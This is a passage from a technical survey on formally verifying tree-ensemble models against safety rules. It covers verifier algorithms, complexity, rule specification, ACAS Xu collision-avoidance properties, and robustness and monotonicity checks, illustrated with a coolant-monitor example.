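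Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, present Veritas, the verifier that Jain and colleagues later used for controllers. It builds up combinations one tree at a time and always continues with the most promising. To find the lowest score under R1, it would start with the two Tree 1 leaves that remain possible at 340 °C or more:

- If Tree 1 outputs 0.2, the lowest compatible value in Tree 2 is −0.4, so the estimate is −0.2.
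- If Tree 1 outputs 0.7, the lowest compatible value is again −0.4, so the estimate is 0.3.

Veritas continues with 0.2, adds −0.4 and gets a complete combination with a score of −0.2. The estimates are never too high, so the alternative can't lead to a score below 0.3 and Veritas doesn't need to explore it.

If Veritas runs out of time, it still returns a lower and an upper bound on the answer, which are often enough to settle a rule. Any complete combination with a score of 0 or less disproves R1, and if every remaining estimate is above 0, R1 is proved without the exact minimum. Devos and colleagues generated random problems on ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with 3 to 8 levels, and allowed 30 seconds for each. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as Chen and colleagues' method. On three of the four datasets, its two bounds were within 50% of each other in more than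 95% of cases.

### Why the cost grows

A single tree is easy to verify. The verifier visits each leaf and checks whether the box of inputs that lead to it overlaps the region the rule covers. If it does, the verifier checks whether the leaf's value satisfies the rule. Chen and colleagues show that finding the smallest input change that alters a tree's answer takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

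In an ensemble, the verifier also has to work out which combinations of leaves, one from each tree, a single input can reach. Each additional six-level tree can multiply the number of combinations by 64. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, although anyone can check a proposed one by running the model on it.

This is because small trees can encode logic puzzles. For example, a puzzle might have 50 conditions such as "A or B or not C", where each letter is a true-or-false input. A three-level tree can output 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With one tree per condition, the trees' total score can reach 50 only if some choice of inputs satisfies all 50 conditions. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a score can reach a given value could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

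Models with few inputs can escape the worst of this. For n trees with L leaves each and k inputs, Chen and colleagues show that the time for an exact check grows no faster than the smaller of

Lⁿ and (2nL)ᵏ.

With 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree and two inputs, the second expression is about 160 million, which a computer can handle. With ten inputs it is about 10⁴¹. Both figures are upper limits, but they show why the number of sensors can matter more than the number of trees.

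Trees that take 784 pixels as input rarely test the same pixel, so the verifier can rule out few combinations of paths through them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to list every box of a digit-recognition ensemble with five trees of ten levels, but gave up after 72 hours.

The training data can also affect verification time. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani retrained their collision models with randomly disturbed copies of the data to make them less sensitive to noise. For a forest of 25 trees with up to 20 levels, the exhaustive check then took 53,387 seconds, up from 2,520. They found that many branches in the original forest ended well before the maximum depth, so it had fewer combinations than its stated size suggested. Real sensor data are also noisy, so a forest trained on them could be harder to verify than one of the same nominal size trained on clean simulations.

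The amount of computation also depends on the rule. A rule that covers a small region excludes most leaves from the start, and if the rule sets a generous limit, bounds alone may settle it. Devos and colleagues point out that the simplest question, how high the score can go over all inputs, requires the widest search.

### Model sizes in published tests

In 2020 Ranzato and Zanella reported that Silva outperformed VoTE. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani objected that the comparison had used different models and time limits, and in 2021 they ran both tools on the same models with the same time limit. They ran the robustness check on 10,500 images of handwritten digits, with a limit of 60 seconds per image on one processor core.

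| Ensemble | Time, Silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, Silva | Memory, VoTE | Images unsettled, Silva / VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, 10 levels | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 / 0 |
| Forest, 50 trees, 10 levels | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 / 20 |
| Forest, 75 trees, 5 levels | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 / 84 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, 10 levels | 136 s | 83 s | 9,591 MB | 155 MB | 0 / 0 |
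| Boosted, 150 trees, 10 levels | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 / 68 |

The difference is modest in speed but very large in memory. VoTE goes at most one step deeper for each tree, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of trees. This makes it practical to run many checks in parallel. Using 32 cores cut the time to check the 75-tree forest from 7,860 to 296 seconds.

More cores did not help with the hardest images, however. The number of unsettled images in that forest rose from 84 to 95, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute to interference between the cores. Difficulty seems concentrated in a few cases, since a single image took 34% of the total time in one of their earlier experiments.

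This matters for industrial rules because a rule such as R1 is one question about a whole region, and it remains unproved if the verifier leaves even a small part of that region unsettled. The digit test consists of 10,500 separate questions, so a verifier that settles 99% of them has still produced a useful result.

A verifier can handle larger ensembles when the model has fewer inputs. In the same study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted models of 200 ten-level trees to imitate the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs. VoTE settled most of the rules in about a second per model, although one rule took about ten minutes.

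More recent tests used ensembles of similar size. Kumar's earthquake model has 100 boosted trees, and in 2025 Calzavara and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 125 trees on images of clothing. Their verifier took less than a second per image. Neither size is an upper limit on what a verifier can handle, and the trees in the larger ensemble were trained to be easy to verify.

### Training an ensemble that is easy to check

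In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) restrict the model so that checking robustness always stays tractable. They call an ensemble large-spread if the thresholds that different trees use for the same input are always more than 2k apart, where k is the most each input can change.

In one of their examples, an input has the value 11 and can change by up to 2. One tree changes its answer if the value falls to 10 or below, and another if it rises above 12. Changing the input can make either tree give a wrong answer, but not both at once. An ordinary verifier has to keep track of such conflicts across all the trees. These conflicts can't arise in a large-spread ensemble, because the range within which an input can move contains thresholds from at most one tree. Changes that affect different trees therefore involve different inputs and can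 always occur together.

The verifier can then analyse each tree separately. For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues find the leaf in each tree that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, and add up these effects. VoTE's first bound is a similar sum, but here the sum is exact, so no splitting is needed. The running time is proportional to the total number of nodes.

The coolant monitor is large-spread for any k below 10, because its temperature thresholds (330 and 350 °C) are 20 apart, and so are its flow thresholds (40% and 60%). At 345 °C and 62% flow, the score is −0.2, so there is no alarm. If each reading can be off by 5, Tree 1 can rise to 0.7 and Tree 2 to 0.1, for a total of 0.8. A reading of 350 °C and 57% produces that score, so the sensor error could set off the alarm.

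The method is fast only for small changes around a known reading. It would not speed up a check of R1, which covers a range wide enough to contain thresholds from both trees. Its speed also depends on how the change is measured. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-hard if the limit applies to the total change across all inputs, or to the number of inputs that change. The verifier then has to choose which trees to affect within a fixed budget, much like choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. They give a method for these cases that was fast in their tests.

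Enforcing the spacing during training reduces accuracy somewhat. The 2023 method trains an ordinary forest, selects the trees whose thresholds conflict least, and moves the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. In most of the tests by Calzavara and colleagues, accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. The largest drop was 10 points, from 98% to 88%, for a forest of 101 trees that detects malicious software. The later method for boosted trees blocks any threshold too close to one that an earlier tree uses. Its accuracy loss was between 0 and 3 points on three datasets with 254 to 784 inputs, and at most 2 points on two spam-detection datasets with 15 and 25 inputs.

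In return, verification becomes predictable. With an ordinary forest of 101 trees, Silva left 166 digit images unsettled after three minutes each, and extending the limit to ten minutes settled none of them. The verifier for large-spread forests settled every image in under a second, though on a different forest. When Calzavara and colleagues later compared boosted ensembles of equal size, neither verifier was always faster. For 500 images of clothing, Silva took 3,448 seconds and their verifier took 4. For 500 digits, with the smallest permitted change, Silva took 1 second and theirs took 13.

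A plant monitor with few inputs might not have room to space its thresholds this way. If the coolant monitor had to tolerate errors of 5 °C and 5 percentage points of flow, thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 10 apart. At most 15 trees could then test temperature between 250 and 400 °C, and at most 10 could test flow, so the ensemble could have no more than 25 trees. Less accurate sensors would lower that number. Ordinary verifiers also handle two-input models best, so the monitor's developer would have little reason to accept the restriction.

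## Safety rules that link inputs to permitted outputs

R1 and R2, the two rules for the coolant monitor, both have the form

for every input x in region A, the output f(x) lies in set B.

Four versions of this form are common. In the table, X is the whole permitted input range, and fₖ(x) is the score that a controller computes for action k.

| Kind of rule | Formula | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
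| Output range | for every x in X, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | A model that sets a valve never requests an opening below 0% or above 100% |
| Threshold on one input | for every x in X, if xᵢ ≥ c then f(x) > 0 | R1: the monitor raises an alarm at 340 °C or more |
| Condition on several inputs | for every x in X, if xᵢ ≥ c and xⱼ < d then f(x) > 0 | The monitor raises an alarm at 340 °C or more when the flow is below 60% |
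| Forbidden action | for every x in A, fᵤ(x) < fₖ(x) for at least one other action k | A burner controller never opens the fuel valve (action u) while the air fan is below its minimum speed |

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the output-range check "plausibility of range". It matters more for boosted trees than for forests. A forest that predicts a quantity averages values from its training data, so its output can't leave their range. Boosted trees add corrections, and the sum can fall outside that range. Suppose one tree outputs 60 or 90 and another −10 or 15. The training data may contain no valve opening above 100%, yet an input that reaches 90 and 15 gives an output of 105%. The negative house price in the Hitachi study is an error of this kind. A developer could clip the output at 100%, but that opening might still be wrong. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that a model can pass both range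 and robustness checks and still be unsafe.

The table's rule on several inputs is R1 with an extra condition. The coolant monitor breaks R1 only at flows of 60% or more, so it satisfies this narrower rule. Each added condition shrinks A, which makes the rule easier to prove, but the proof then covers fewer inputs.

Some verifiers also limit the shape the input set A can take. Gisolfi's tool TEA accepts one interval per input, so it can't check a rule that applies when the outlet is more than 30 °C hotter than the inlet, or one based on conservation of mass. An SMT solver can handle the temperature rule.

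A rule that forbids an action holds if, at every point in A, some other action scores higher. Jain and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not move forward into a wall. Turning left might score highest in one part of A and turning right in another, so the verifier may have to split A before it can prove the rule. A rule that requires an action is stricter, because that action must score higher than every alternative throughout A.

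### Where the rules come from

Hazard analysis is the most systematic source of safety rules. Engineers go through the plant part by part, ask how each part could deviate from normal, and record what would follow and what should prevent it. The result may be a requirement such as "the operator must have a warning before the coolant overheats", which a verifier can't check until someone specifies it in numbers. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which concerns robots for safety-critical work, uses a program called FRET for part of the work of making requirements checkable. The engineer writes the requirement in a restricted form of English that states the component, condition, response and timing, and FRET translates it into a logical formula.

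A timing rule such as "raise an alarm within 10 seconds" has no meaning for a tree whose only inputs are the current temperature and flow. The engineer has to drop the time limit or give the model earlier readings as inputs. Hazard analysis misses any failure that nobody on the team thought of.

Most plants already have numerical limits. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, and a trip shuts a machine down when a reading crosses a limit. Both are easy to turn into rules, but a rule for an alarm may need a lower limit than the trip. If the plant trips at 360 °C, an alarm at 360 °C comes too late to help the operator. If the temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute, an alarm at 340 °C gives ten minutes' warning. Limits can also go out of date when engineers replace a sensor, and some apply only in one mode of operation, such as start-up.

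Physics and expert judgement can supply rules for conditions that are rare in the data, as in Kumar's earthquake study, but these rules may rest on unstated assumptions. In *Tree Ensemble Property Verification from A Testing Perspective*, Wang, Hou and colleagues imagine traffic experts who say that two cars less than 5 metres apart are bound to collide if both are travelling faster than 120 km/h. This rule leaves out the difference in speed. One car can follow another at that distance without a collision if their speeds are equal, so a verifier would report a violation in a model that correctly predicted no collision. For their experiments, Wang and colleagues generated 100 random rules per dataset because they weren't experts in the subjects. Such rules can be used to test how well a tool works, but they can't show whether a model is safe.

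People also make mistakes when they write rules down. Gisolfi tested rules for a hospital monitor that decides whether a bedside alert is serious enough for a doctor. His list of rules requires a high-severity alert at a heart rate of 130 or less, which would include almost every healthy adult. The experiments used the intended rule, which requires the alert at a heart rate above 130.

### Mining rules from data

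When nobody can supply a rule, a program can propose candidates. Gisolfi's sparse sub-rectangle method searches the training data for rectangles where nearly all examples belong to one class. It arranges the examples on a grid, using two inputs at a time. Examples of the wanted class count as positive and the others as negative, so the rectangle with the highest total tends to be large and nearly pure.

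A program can find the best stretch of a single row in one pass by adding up the values from left to right and starting again whenever the running total falls below zero. On a grid, it adds together the rows from each possible top row to each possible bottom row, then runs the same search on the result.

Gisolfi speeds this up by arranging the columns in a binary tree. Each node stores the total for its columns, the best stretch anywhere within them, and the best stretches that touch their left and right edges. For a node with a left half L and a right half R, the best stretch lies in L, lies in R or crosses the middle:

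best = max(best(L), best(R), right(L) + left(R)).

Here right(L) is the best stretch that touches L's right edge, and left(R) is the best that touches R's left edge. A new example changes only the nodes above its column, and the program can skip empty cells. The number of inputs affects the running time more than the number of examples does, because the method examines every pair of inputs. In Gisolfi's tests on 95 public datasets, the method finished within about 100 seconds for data with roughly 1,000 inputs.

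The verifier then checks whether the model gives the expected class throughout the rectangle. On a public image dataset with 19 inputs, a forest satisfied one mined rule everywhere except in two boxes, which the verifier listed. Gisolfi found that such exceptions are often few or contain no data.

His aim was to explain what a model does, but a safety rule has to state what the model should do. No rectangle will represent a fault that never occurred in the data. Searching all 171 pairs of the 19 inputs may also produce some rectangles that look pure by chance. An engineer therefore still has to judge each proposed rule. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), domain experts judged properties that a program had extracted from an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and they confirmed some that were new.

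### Ten rules for aircraft collision avoidance

That network belongs to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system reads the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its previous advisory. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

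The original lookup table took more than 2 GB of memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to replace it, one for each pairing of the five possible previous advisories with nine time values. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, set out ten rules for these networks. The networks select the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the tree controllers described earlier select the one with the highest.

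*SpecRepair* (2021) gives the exact numbers for rule 1. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away, the aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 60 feet per second or less, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

The table shows the results for the original networks and for the new networks and single decision tree that Gisolfi trained later. He also used Reluplex to check the new networks, and he used TEA to check the tree. "Clear" means "clear of conflict".

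| Rule | Original networks | Gisolfi's networks | Gisolfi's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear is at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | not tested | not tested |
| 2. Same situation: clear is not the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 broke it | not tested | not tested |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never clear | 42 proved | proved, 7,214 s | proved, 9 s |
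| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: never clear | 42 proved | broken, 21,145 s | proved, 81 s |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | proved | broken, 2,809 s | broken, 9 s |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear | proved | timed out | broken, 7 s |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out | timed out | proved, 283 s |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear or weak left | broken | broken, 285 s | broken, 4 s |
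| 9. Intruder near, previously weak right: strong left | proved | broken, 66 s | broken, 12 s |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear | proved | broken, 18,442 s | broken, 7 s |

Rules 5 to 10 each apply to one of the original 45 networks. Checking rule 8 revealed a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Rule 2 turned out to be a bad rule, since 35 of the 36 networks it covered broke it in ways the researchers later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn even when the intruder is far away.

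The English wording of rule 3 also doesn't mention that the original proof covered only 42 of the 45 networks. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) found that two of the other three break the rule. Those two apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have 60 or 80 seconds before they lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may well be reasonable with that much time left, but an engineer who read only the English rule would expect the proof to cover those cases.

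### Why trees broke rules that their training data obeyed

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked the same ten rules on their boosted ACAS Xu models of 200 trees each. They had used two million samples for each of the 45 combinations and filtered the data so that no training example broke a rule. The models were more than 95% accurate, but VoTE still found violations.

One reason is that a tree must place each threshold somewhere between two examples. Suppose the training data for a one-tree coolant monitor include a reading of 331 °C labelled "no alarm" and one of 352 °C labelled "alarm", with none in between. A training program that splits halfway puts the threshold at 341.5 °C. The tree then gives no alarm at 341 °C and breaks R1, although every training example obeys it.

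Two million samples still leave such gaps when there are five inputs, because an evenly spaced grid of that size has only about 18 values per input (18⁵ ≈ 1.9 million). Filtering can widen the gaps by removing examples from a rule's region. Neighbouring examples outside the region then have more influence on the model's outputs inside it. An accuracy of 95% also allows one wrong advisory in 20, and ordinary training doesn't keep these errors out of the regions that the rules cover.

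Perfect accuracy on the training data doesn't prevent violations either. The real ACAS Xu table isn't public, so Gisolfi generated a similar one and grew a tree until it reproduced every entry. The tree still broke five of the eight rules he tested. Each violation must therefore occur at inputs between table entries or come from the table itself.

Gisolfi's substitute table is a likely cause of the violations of rules 5, 9 and 10. The original networks satisfied these rules, but his networks, trained on the substitute table, broke all three, as did his tree. He expects that training on the original data would have reproduced the original results. His finding that trees were safer than networks is based on rule 4 alone, and he attributes that difference to the networks' slightly worse fit (99.67% accuracy).

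The evidence on speed is stronger, because Gisolfi ran both verifiers on the same computers. On the rules that both verifiers settled, checking the tree was between 5 and about 2,500 times faster than checking the network. Faster methods for verifying networks have since narrowed the gap. On one network that satisfies rule 3, Reluplex took 231 seconds, and two later methods took 9 and 20 seconds.

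### Rules that are true because nothing can break them

If region A is empty, the rule is always true, because no input can violate it. Suppose an engineer copies R1's limit from a document that uses kelvin and enters T ≥ 613 instead of T ≥ 340. The coolant monitor's input range stops at 400, so the solver finds no counterexample and the verifier reports a proof, even though the monitor breaks the intended rule.

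The engineer can catch this by removing the condition on the output and asking the solver to find any input in A. Another way is to also check the opposite rule, that the monitor never raises an alarm in A. If the verifier proves both rules, A is empty.

The problem is harder to notice when an assumption removes only the dangerous inputs. Engineers add known relationships between sensors to exclude impossible readings. Suppose a healthy pump always delivers at least 50% flow above 300 °C, and the engineer adds this to the formula. This excludes many false counterexamples, but it also excludes the low flow that a failed pump could produce above 300 °C, so the verifier would check R2, the low-flow rule, only at 300 °C or below. Conservation of energy is safe to add because it holds in every condition, but a relationship that holds only while the machine is healthy is unsafe, at least for a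 monitor that has to detect faults.

For the hospital monitor, Gisolfi trained two forests of ten trees, one on a doctor's labels and one on a nurse's, and wrote six rules. Neither forest satisfied any of the rules over the whole input range, which includes impossible readings where diastolic blood pressure is higher than systolic. He therefore excluded unlikely inputs by checking only those close to one of the 837 training examples, first within 0.08 standard deviations and then within 0.25.

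This restriction can also exclude every input a rule applies to. Both forests passed the rule that a heart rate of 20 or less must produce a high-severity alert. But Gisolfi's plot of the inputs within 0.08 standard deviations shows no heart rates that low, so the rule probably held there because it applied to no inputs.

### Rules that a constant alarm satisfies

R1 and R2 both require alarms, so a monitor that raises one at every reading satisfies both. Gisolfi encountered this problem when he varied the threshold at which the trees in his forests vote for a high-severity alert. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts. At 0, the forest gives a high-severity alert for every patient, so any rule that requires an alert holds at some threshold.

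The goal was to find the highest threshold at which each rule held, since that gives the fewest false alarms. One rule required a high-severity alert when blood oxygen was 75% or lower. Within 0.08 standard deviations of the training data, the nurse's forest satisfied this rule at thresholds up to 0.27, but the doctor's satisfied it only at 0, where the model is useless. Neither forest satisfied a rule about high blood pressure at any threshold above 0.

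A developer can guard against this with a rule that requires silence. For the coolant monitor, it could be:

- **R3.** The monitor raises no alarm below 330 °C when the flow is 40% or more. For every T from 250 to 400 and every q from 0 to 100, if T < 330 and q ≥ 40 then f(T, q) ≤ 0.

R3 rules out a monitor that always raises the alarm, and the coolant monitor satisfies it with a score of −0.9. Rules 6 and 10 for ACAS Xu similarly rule out a system that always advises a turn. A controller that always shuts the plant down would satisfy most forbidden-action rules, so the rule set needs at least one rule that requires the controller to keep the plant running.

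The regions of opposing rules must not overlap, or no model could satisfy them all. R3's region does not overlap with that of R1 or R2. Under the three rules, the monitor may give either answer only at temperatures from 330 °C to just below 340 °C with flows of 40% or more. The developer has to judge its behaviour there by testing.

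## Robustness to sensor error, monotonicity and sensitivity

Rules R1 to R3 state the right output for each input they cover. Engineers can't always write such a rule, but they may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For instance, if two readings differ by less than the sensor error, the monitor should usually give the same output for both. If the temperature rises and nothing else changes, an alarm should not stop.

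Four properties of this type are common. In the formulas, f(x) is the score, c(x) is the class (alarm or no alarm), X is the permitted input range, and εᵢ is the largest error in input i.

- **Local robustness at a reading x.** For every x′ in X, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i, then c(x′) = c(x).
- **Global robustness.** For every x and x′ in X, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i, then c(x′) = c(x).
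- **Monotonicity in input i.** For every x and x′ in X that agree on all other inputs, if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ then f(x) ≤ f(x′). For an input that should lower the score, such as flow, the last inequality becomes f(x) ≥ f(x′).
- **Insensitivity to a set of inputs S.** For every x and x′ in X that agree on all inputs outside S, c(x) = c(x′). A model that breaks this property is sensitive to S.

Local robustness is the easiest to check because x is known. The verifier runs the model on x and then has to prove the ordinary rule that every input in a small box around x has the class c(x). In the other three properties, neither x nor x′ is fixed. To check them with an SMT solver, the user encodes the trees twice, once for x and once for x′, and adds the conditions that link the two inputs.

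### Robustness at a single reading

The coolant monitor is not robust at readings of 345 °C and 62% flow, where it raises no alarm. If the flow sensor reads 3 percentage points too high, the true flow is 59% and the score should be 0.3, which would raise an alarm.

At 345 °C and 70% flow, sensor errors of up to 2 °C and 3 percentage points do not change the monitor's output. The true values lie between 343 and 347 °C and between 67% and 73%, and neither tree has a threshold in those ranges. The monitor is therefore robust here, but it is wrong at every point in the box because it raises no alarm, and R1 requires one at 340 °C or more. A robustness check cannot detect this error because it compares the model's outputs only with each other, not with the requirement.

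Some researchers therefore build correctness into the definition. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, call an output "stable" if small changes to the input leave it the same, and "robust" only if it is also correct. They note that a classifier that always gives the same answer is stable everywhere. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, report four measures that Ranzato and Zanella had defined for Silva:

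| | Output stays the same | Output can change |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Robustness | Fragility |
| Output is wrong | Vulnerability | Breakage |

The reading at 345 °C and 70% flow counts towards vulnerability. The monitor fails to raise the alarm, and would fail even with perfect sensors.

These definitions let every input vary independently, but real errors are often linked. Rotating a camera, for example, changes all the pixels together. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani checked digit images under rotations of up to 10 degrees. They computed each pixel's value at 1,001 angles, took the lowest and highest, and widened that interval to allow for lighting changes. VoTE then checked the box formed by all the intervals. Robustness was far below accuracy, even for models trained on rotated images. The method may account for some of that gap, because the box also contains many images that no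 rotation produces.

A robustness score also depends on which readings the developer tests. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is robust on 70% of one test set but 40% of another, although both sets represent the same data. They propose a stricter property, resilience, which requires the model to be robust at the test reading and stable at every reading in a neighbourhood around it.

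For instance, at 353 °C and 70% flow, the coolant monitor correctly raises an alarm, and an error of 2 °C can't switch it off. The same error can switch off the alarm at 351 °C, a reading that could just as easily have been in the test set. The monitor is therefore not resilient at 353 °C if the neighbourhood extends 2 °C each way. When the errors and the neighbourhood are both boxes, as here, resilience is the same as robustness with the two margins added together, giving 4 °C.

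### Why no classifier with two classes in use is robust everywhere

Only a model that assigns every input the same class can be globally robust. Suppose a model assigns different classes to inputs a and b. We can choose points along the straight line from a to b, including both ends, so that neighbouring points differ by less than the error margin εᵢ in every variable i. Since a and b have different classes, the class must change between two neighbouring points, and that pair violates global robustness. The argument works for any error margins greater than zero. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore apply robustness only to inputs farther from a class boundary than the error margin.

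With sensor errors of 2 °C and 3 points, the coolant monitor is not robust in a strip along its alarm boundary that covers 5.6% of the input range. If the plant overheats at a steady 70% flow, it crosses this strip between 348 and 352 °C. Robustness is violated there only because the alarm has to come on at some temperature.

A violation can therefore be either an error or a correctly placed decision boundary, and the training data may help to tell which. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for violations around 2,200 test samples of a public model and found 258. In 35 cases, the training data near the sample contained both classes, so a change of output was expected. In 137 cases, all the nearby training samples had the same class, which makes an error more likely. The other 86 had too little data nearby to judge. The proportions vary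 widely between models. In one that predicts diabetes, 389 of 392 violations had training samples of both classes nearby.

There are two ways to weaken global robustness so that a useful model can satisfy it. One is to let the model return no answer for some inputs. Calzavara and colleagues compute a region in which the classifier is certainly stable, keep its answers there, and return "no reliable prediction" everywhere else. Two nearby inputs then cannot receive opposite answers. The plant's engineers still have to decide what the system does when the model gives no answer. Treating a missing answer as an alarm will produce more false alarms.

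The other is to let the class change but limit how sharply the model's confidence can change. Gisolfi requires that the share of trees voting for a class never change by more than a set amount between nearby inputs. He trained two forests of ten trees on the same data, and their boundaries looked equally reasonable. In one forest, 60% of the votes changed between two inputs less than 0.1 apart, but he proved that this never happens in the other. The coolant monitor would do badly on a test like this, because its score jumps from its lowest value, −0.9, to its highest, 1.3, between 329 °C with 41% flow and 331 °C with 39% flow.

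### Accuracy and robustness in vehicle-collision models

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured how robustness changes as trees get deeper. Their models use six inputs, including distance, speed and direction, to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. They trained the models on 30,000 simulated cases and used VoTE to check 3,000 test cases. A case passed if the model's answer was correct for every combination of input changes of up to 0.05 in either direction, which is 5% of the range for most inputs.

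They then repeated the study with noisy training data. For each original case, they added 25 copies with random errors of up to 0.05 in every input. The table shows the results for ensembles of 25 trees, where "robust" means both correct and unchanged.

| Model | Levels | Accurate | Robust | Accurate, noisy training | Robust, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 89.1% | 60.0% |
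| Forest | 15 | 92.9% | 35.1% | 92.2% | 42.4% |
| Forest | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 93.7% | 32.7% |
| Boosted | 5 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 93.1% | 46.2% |
| Boosted | 10 | 95.7% | 34.0% | 94.7% | 34.2% |
| Boosted | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 94.8% | 32.5% |

Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust, and the most accurate forest was the least robust. Gisolfi repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. He suggests that deeper trees are less robust because an input passes through more comparisons, and an error can change the result of any of them. His five-level forest of 25 trees kept the same answer in 78.5% of cases, but it was right in only 82.8%.

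The pattern doesn't hold for every problem. On handwritten digits, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that increasing the depth of a 25-tree forest from 10 to 20 levels raised accuracy from 94.2% to 96.4% and robustness from 74.8% to 83.7%. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on their own model.

Training on noisy data helped the shallow models most. It raised robustness by up to 10.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but for the deepest boosted model both robustness and accuracy fell. One possible reason is that every noisy copy kept the label of the original case. If the vehicles only just collide in the original, a copy that places them slightly farther apart may describe a near miss but is still labelled "collision". The models trained on noisy data also took longer to verify.

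Even the best of these models was robust in only 60% of cases, but the test is severe because it allows all six inputs to be wrong at once, in the worst possible combination. A margin based on the real sensors' specifications would give a more useful figure.

### Radiation monitors at ports of entry

Gisolfi also studied models for radiation portal monitors, the sensors that scan vehicles at ports of entry to the United States. Many harmless materials are slightly radioactive and trigger these sensors, and staff then inspect the vehicle by hand. The models are meant to reduce this work by recognising harmless sources without missing dangerous ones. Physicists supplied the training data, which combine real scans with synthetic threats.

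The test set had more than 100,000 scans with over 300 inputs each. Gisolfi first let all the inputs vary together. When each input could change by up to 0.001 standard deviations, the output of the model he tested stayed the same for 99.4% of scans, but this fell to 22.3% at 0.01 and 6.1% at 0.1. With hundreds of inputs, a tiny error in each is often enough to change the result. More than a million checks took about two and a half hours on 88 processors.

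More specifically, the physicists wanted to know whether the type of vehicle could make a model rate a dangerous source as safe. Gisolfi let about ten vehicle attributes, including size and payload, change by up to three standard deviations and kept all other inputs fixed. He checked six models, all about 98.6% to 98.7% accurate. For three of them, he proved that no such change could alter the answer for any scan in the test set. The other three failed this check on between 0.002% and 0.044% of the scans.

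In one of these failures, a model rated a scan as dangerous but would have rated it as safe for a slightly smaller vehicle with slightly less payload. Random testing would probably have missed this, because the size attribute could vary by about 432 in either direction and the error occurred only between 0 and 5.6.

The proofs cover only inputs close to the test scans. They also don't rule out that a smuggler could gain by changing vehicles, because a different vehicle would block a different amount of radiation and so change the sensor readings, which the proofs hold fixed.

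Gisolfi then used robustness to choose between the models. He argued that a good model should be robust when it is right but not when it is wrong, because a fragile error is at least close to the correct answer. For each model, he sampled correct alarms, false alarms, correct clearances and missed threats, and searched for the largest margin within which each output stayed the same. He measured this margin in interquartile ranges, the spread of the middle half of an input's values.

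The table shows, for three of the models, the share of outputs that stayed the same when every input could change by one interquartile range. The alarm threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. M1 and M5 had passed the vehicle test, and M2 had failed it.

| Outcome | M1 | M2 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 1.4% | 74.6% | 46.6% |
| Correct clearances | 74.6% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| False alarms | 1.6% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
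| Missed threats | 24.4% | 13.6% | 25.4% |

By this measure, Gisolfi favoured M2 and another model, M0, but both had failed the vehicle test, though only on a handful of scans. An engineer who requires the vehicle property might instead choose M5, which kept far more of its correct alarms than M1 did.

Robust errors can be common. With sensor error of up to a quarter of an interquartile range, 71.6% of M2's missed threats stayed missed. Sensor error of that size can't explain most of M2's misses, and better sensors would not prevent them.

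### Monotonicity

Engineers often know which way an output should move when an input rises, even if they can't say at what input value the output should change. For example, an alarm score should never fall because the coolant is hotter or rise because the flow is higher.

An ensemble is monotone in an input if each of its trees is. To prove this for temperature, take two inputs x and x′ that differ only in temperature, with x′ the hotter. If every tree is monotone, then tⱼ(x) ≤ tⱼ(x′) for every tree j. Adding these inequalities gives

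t₁(x) + … + tₙ(x) ≤ t₁(x′) + … + tₙ(x′).

The later processing of the sum preserves this order, as it does for VoTE's bounds, so the result holds for forests and for boosted models with two classes.

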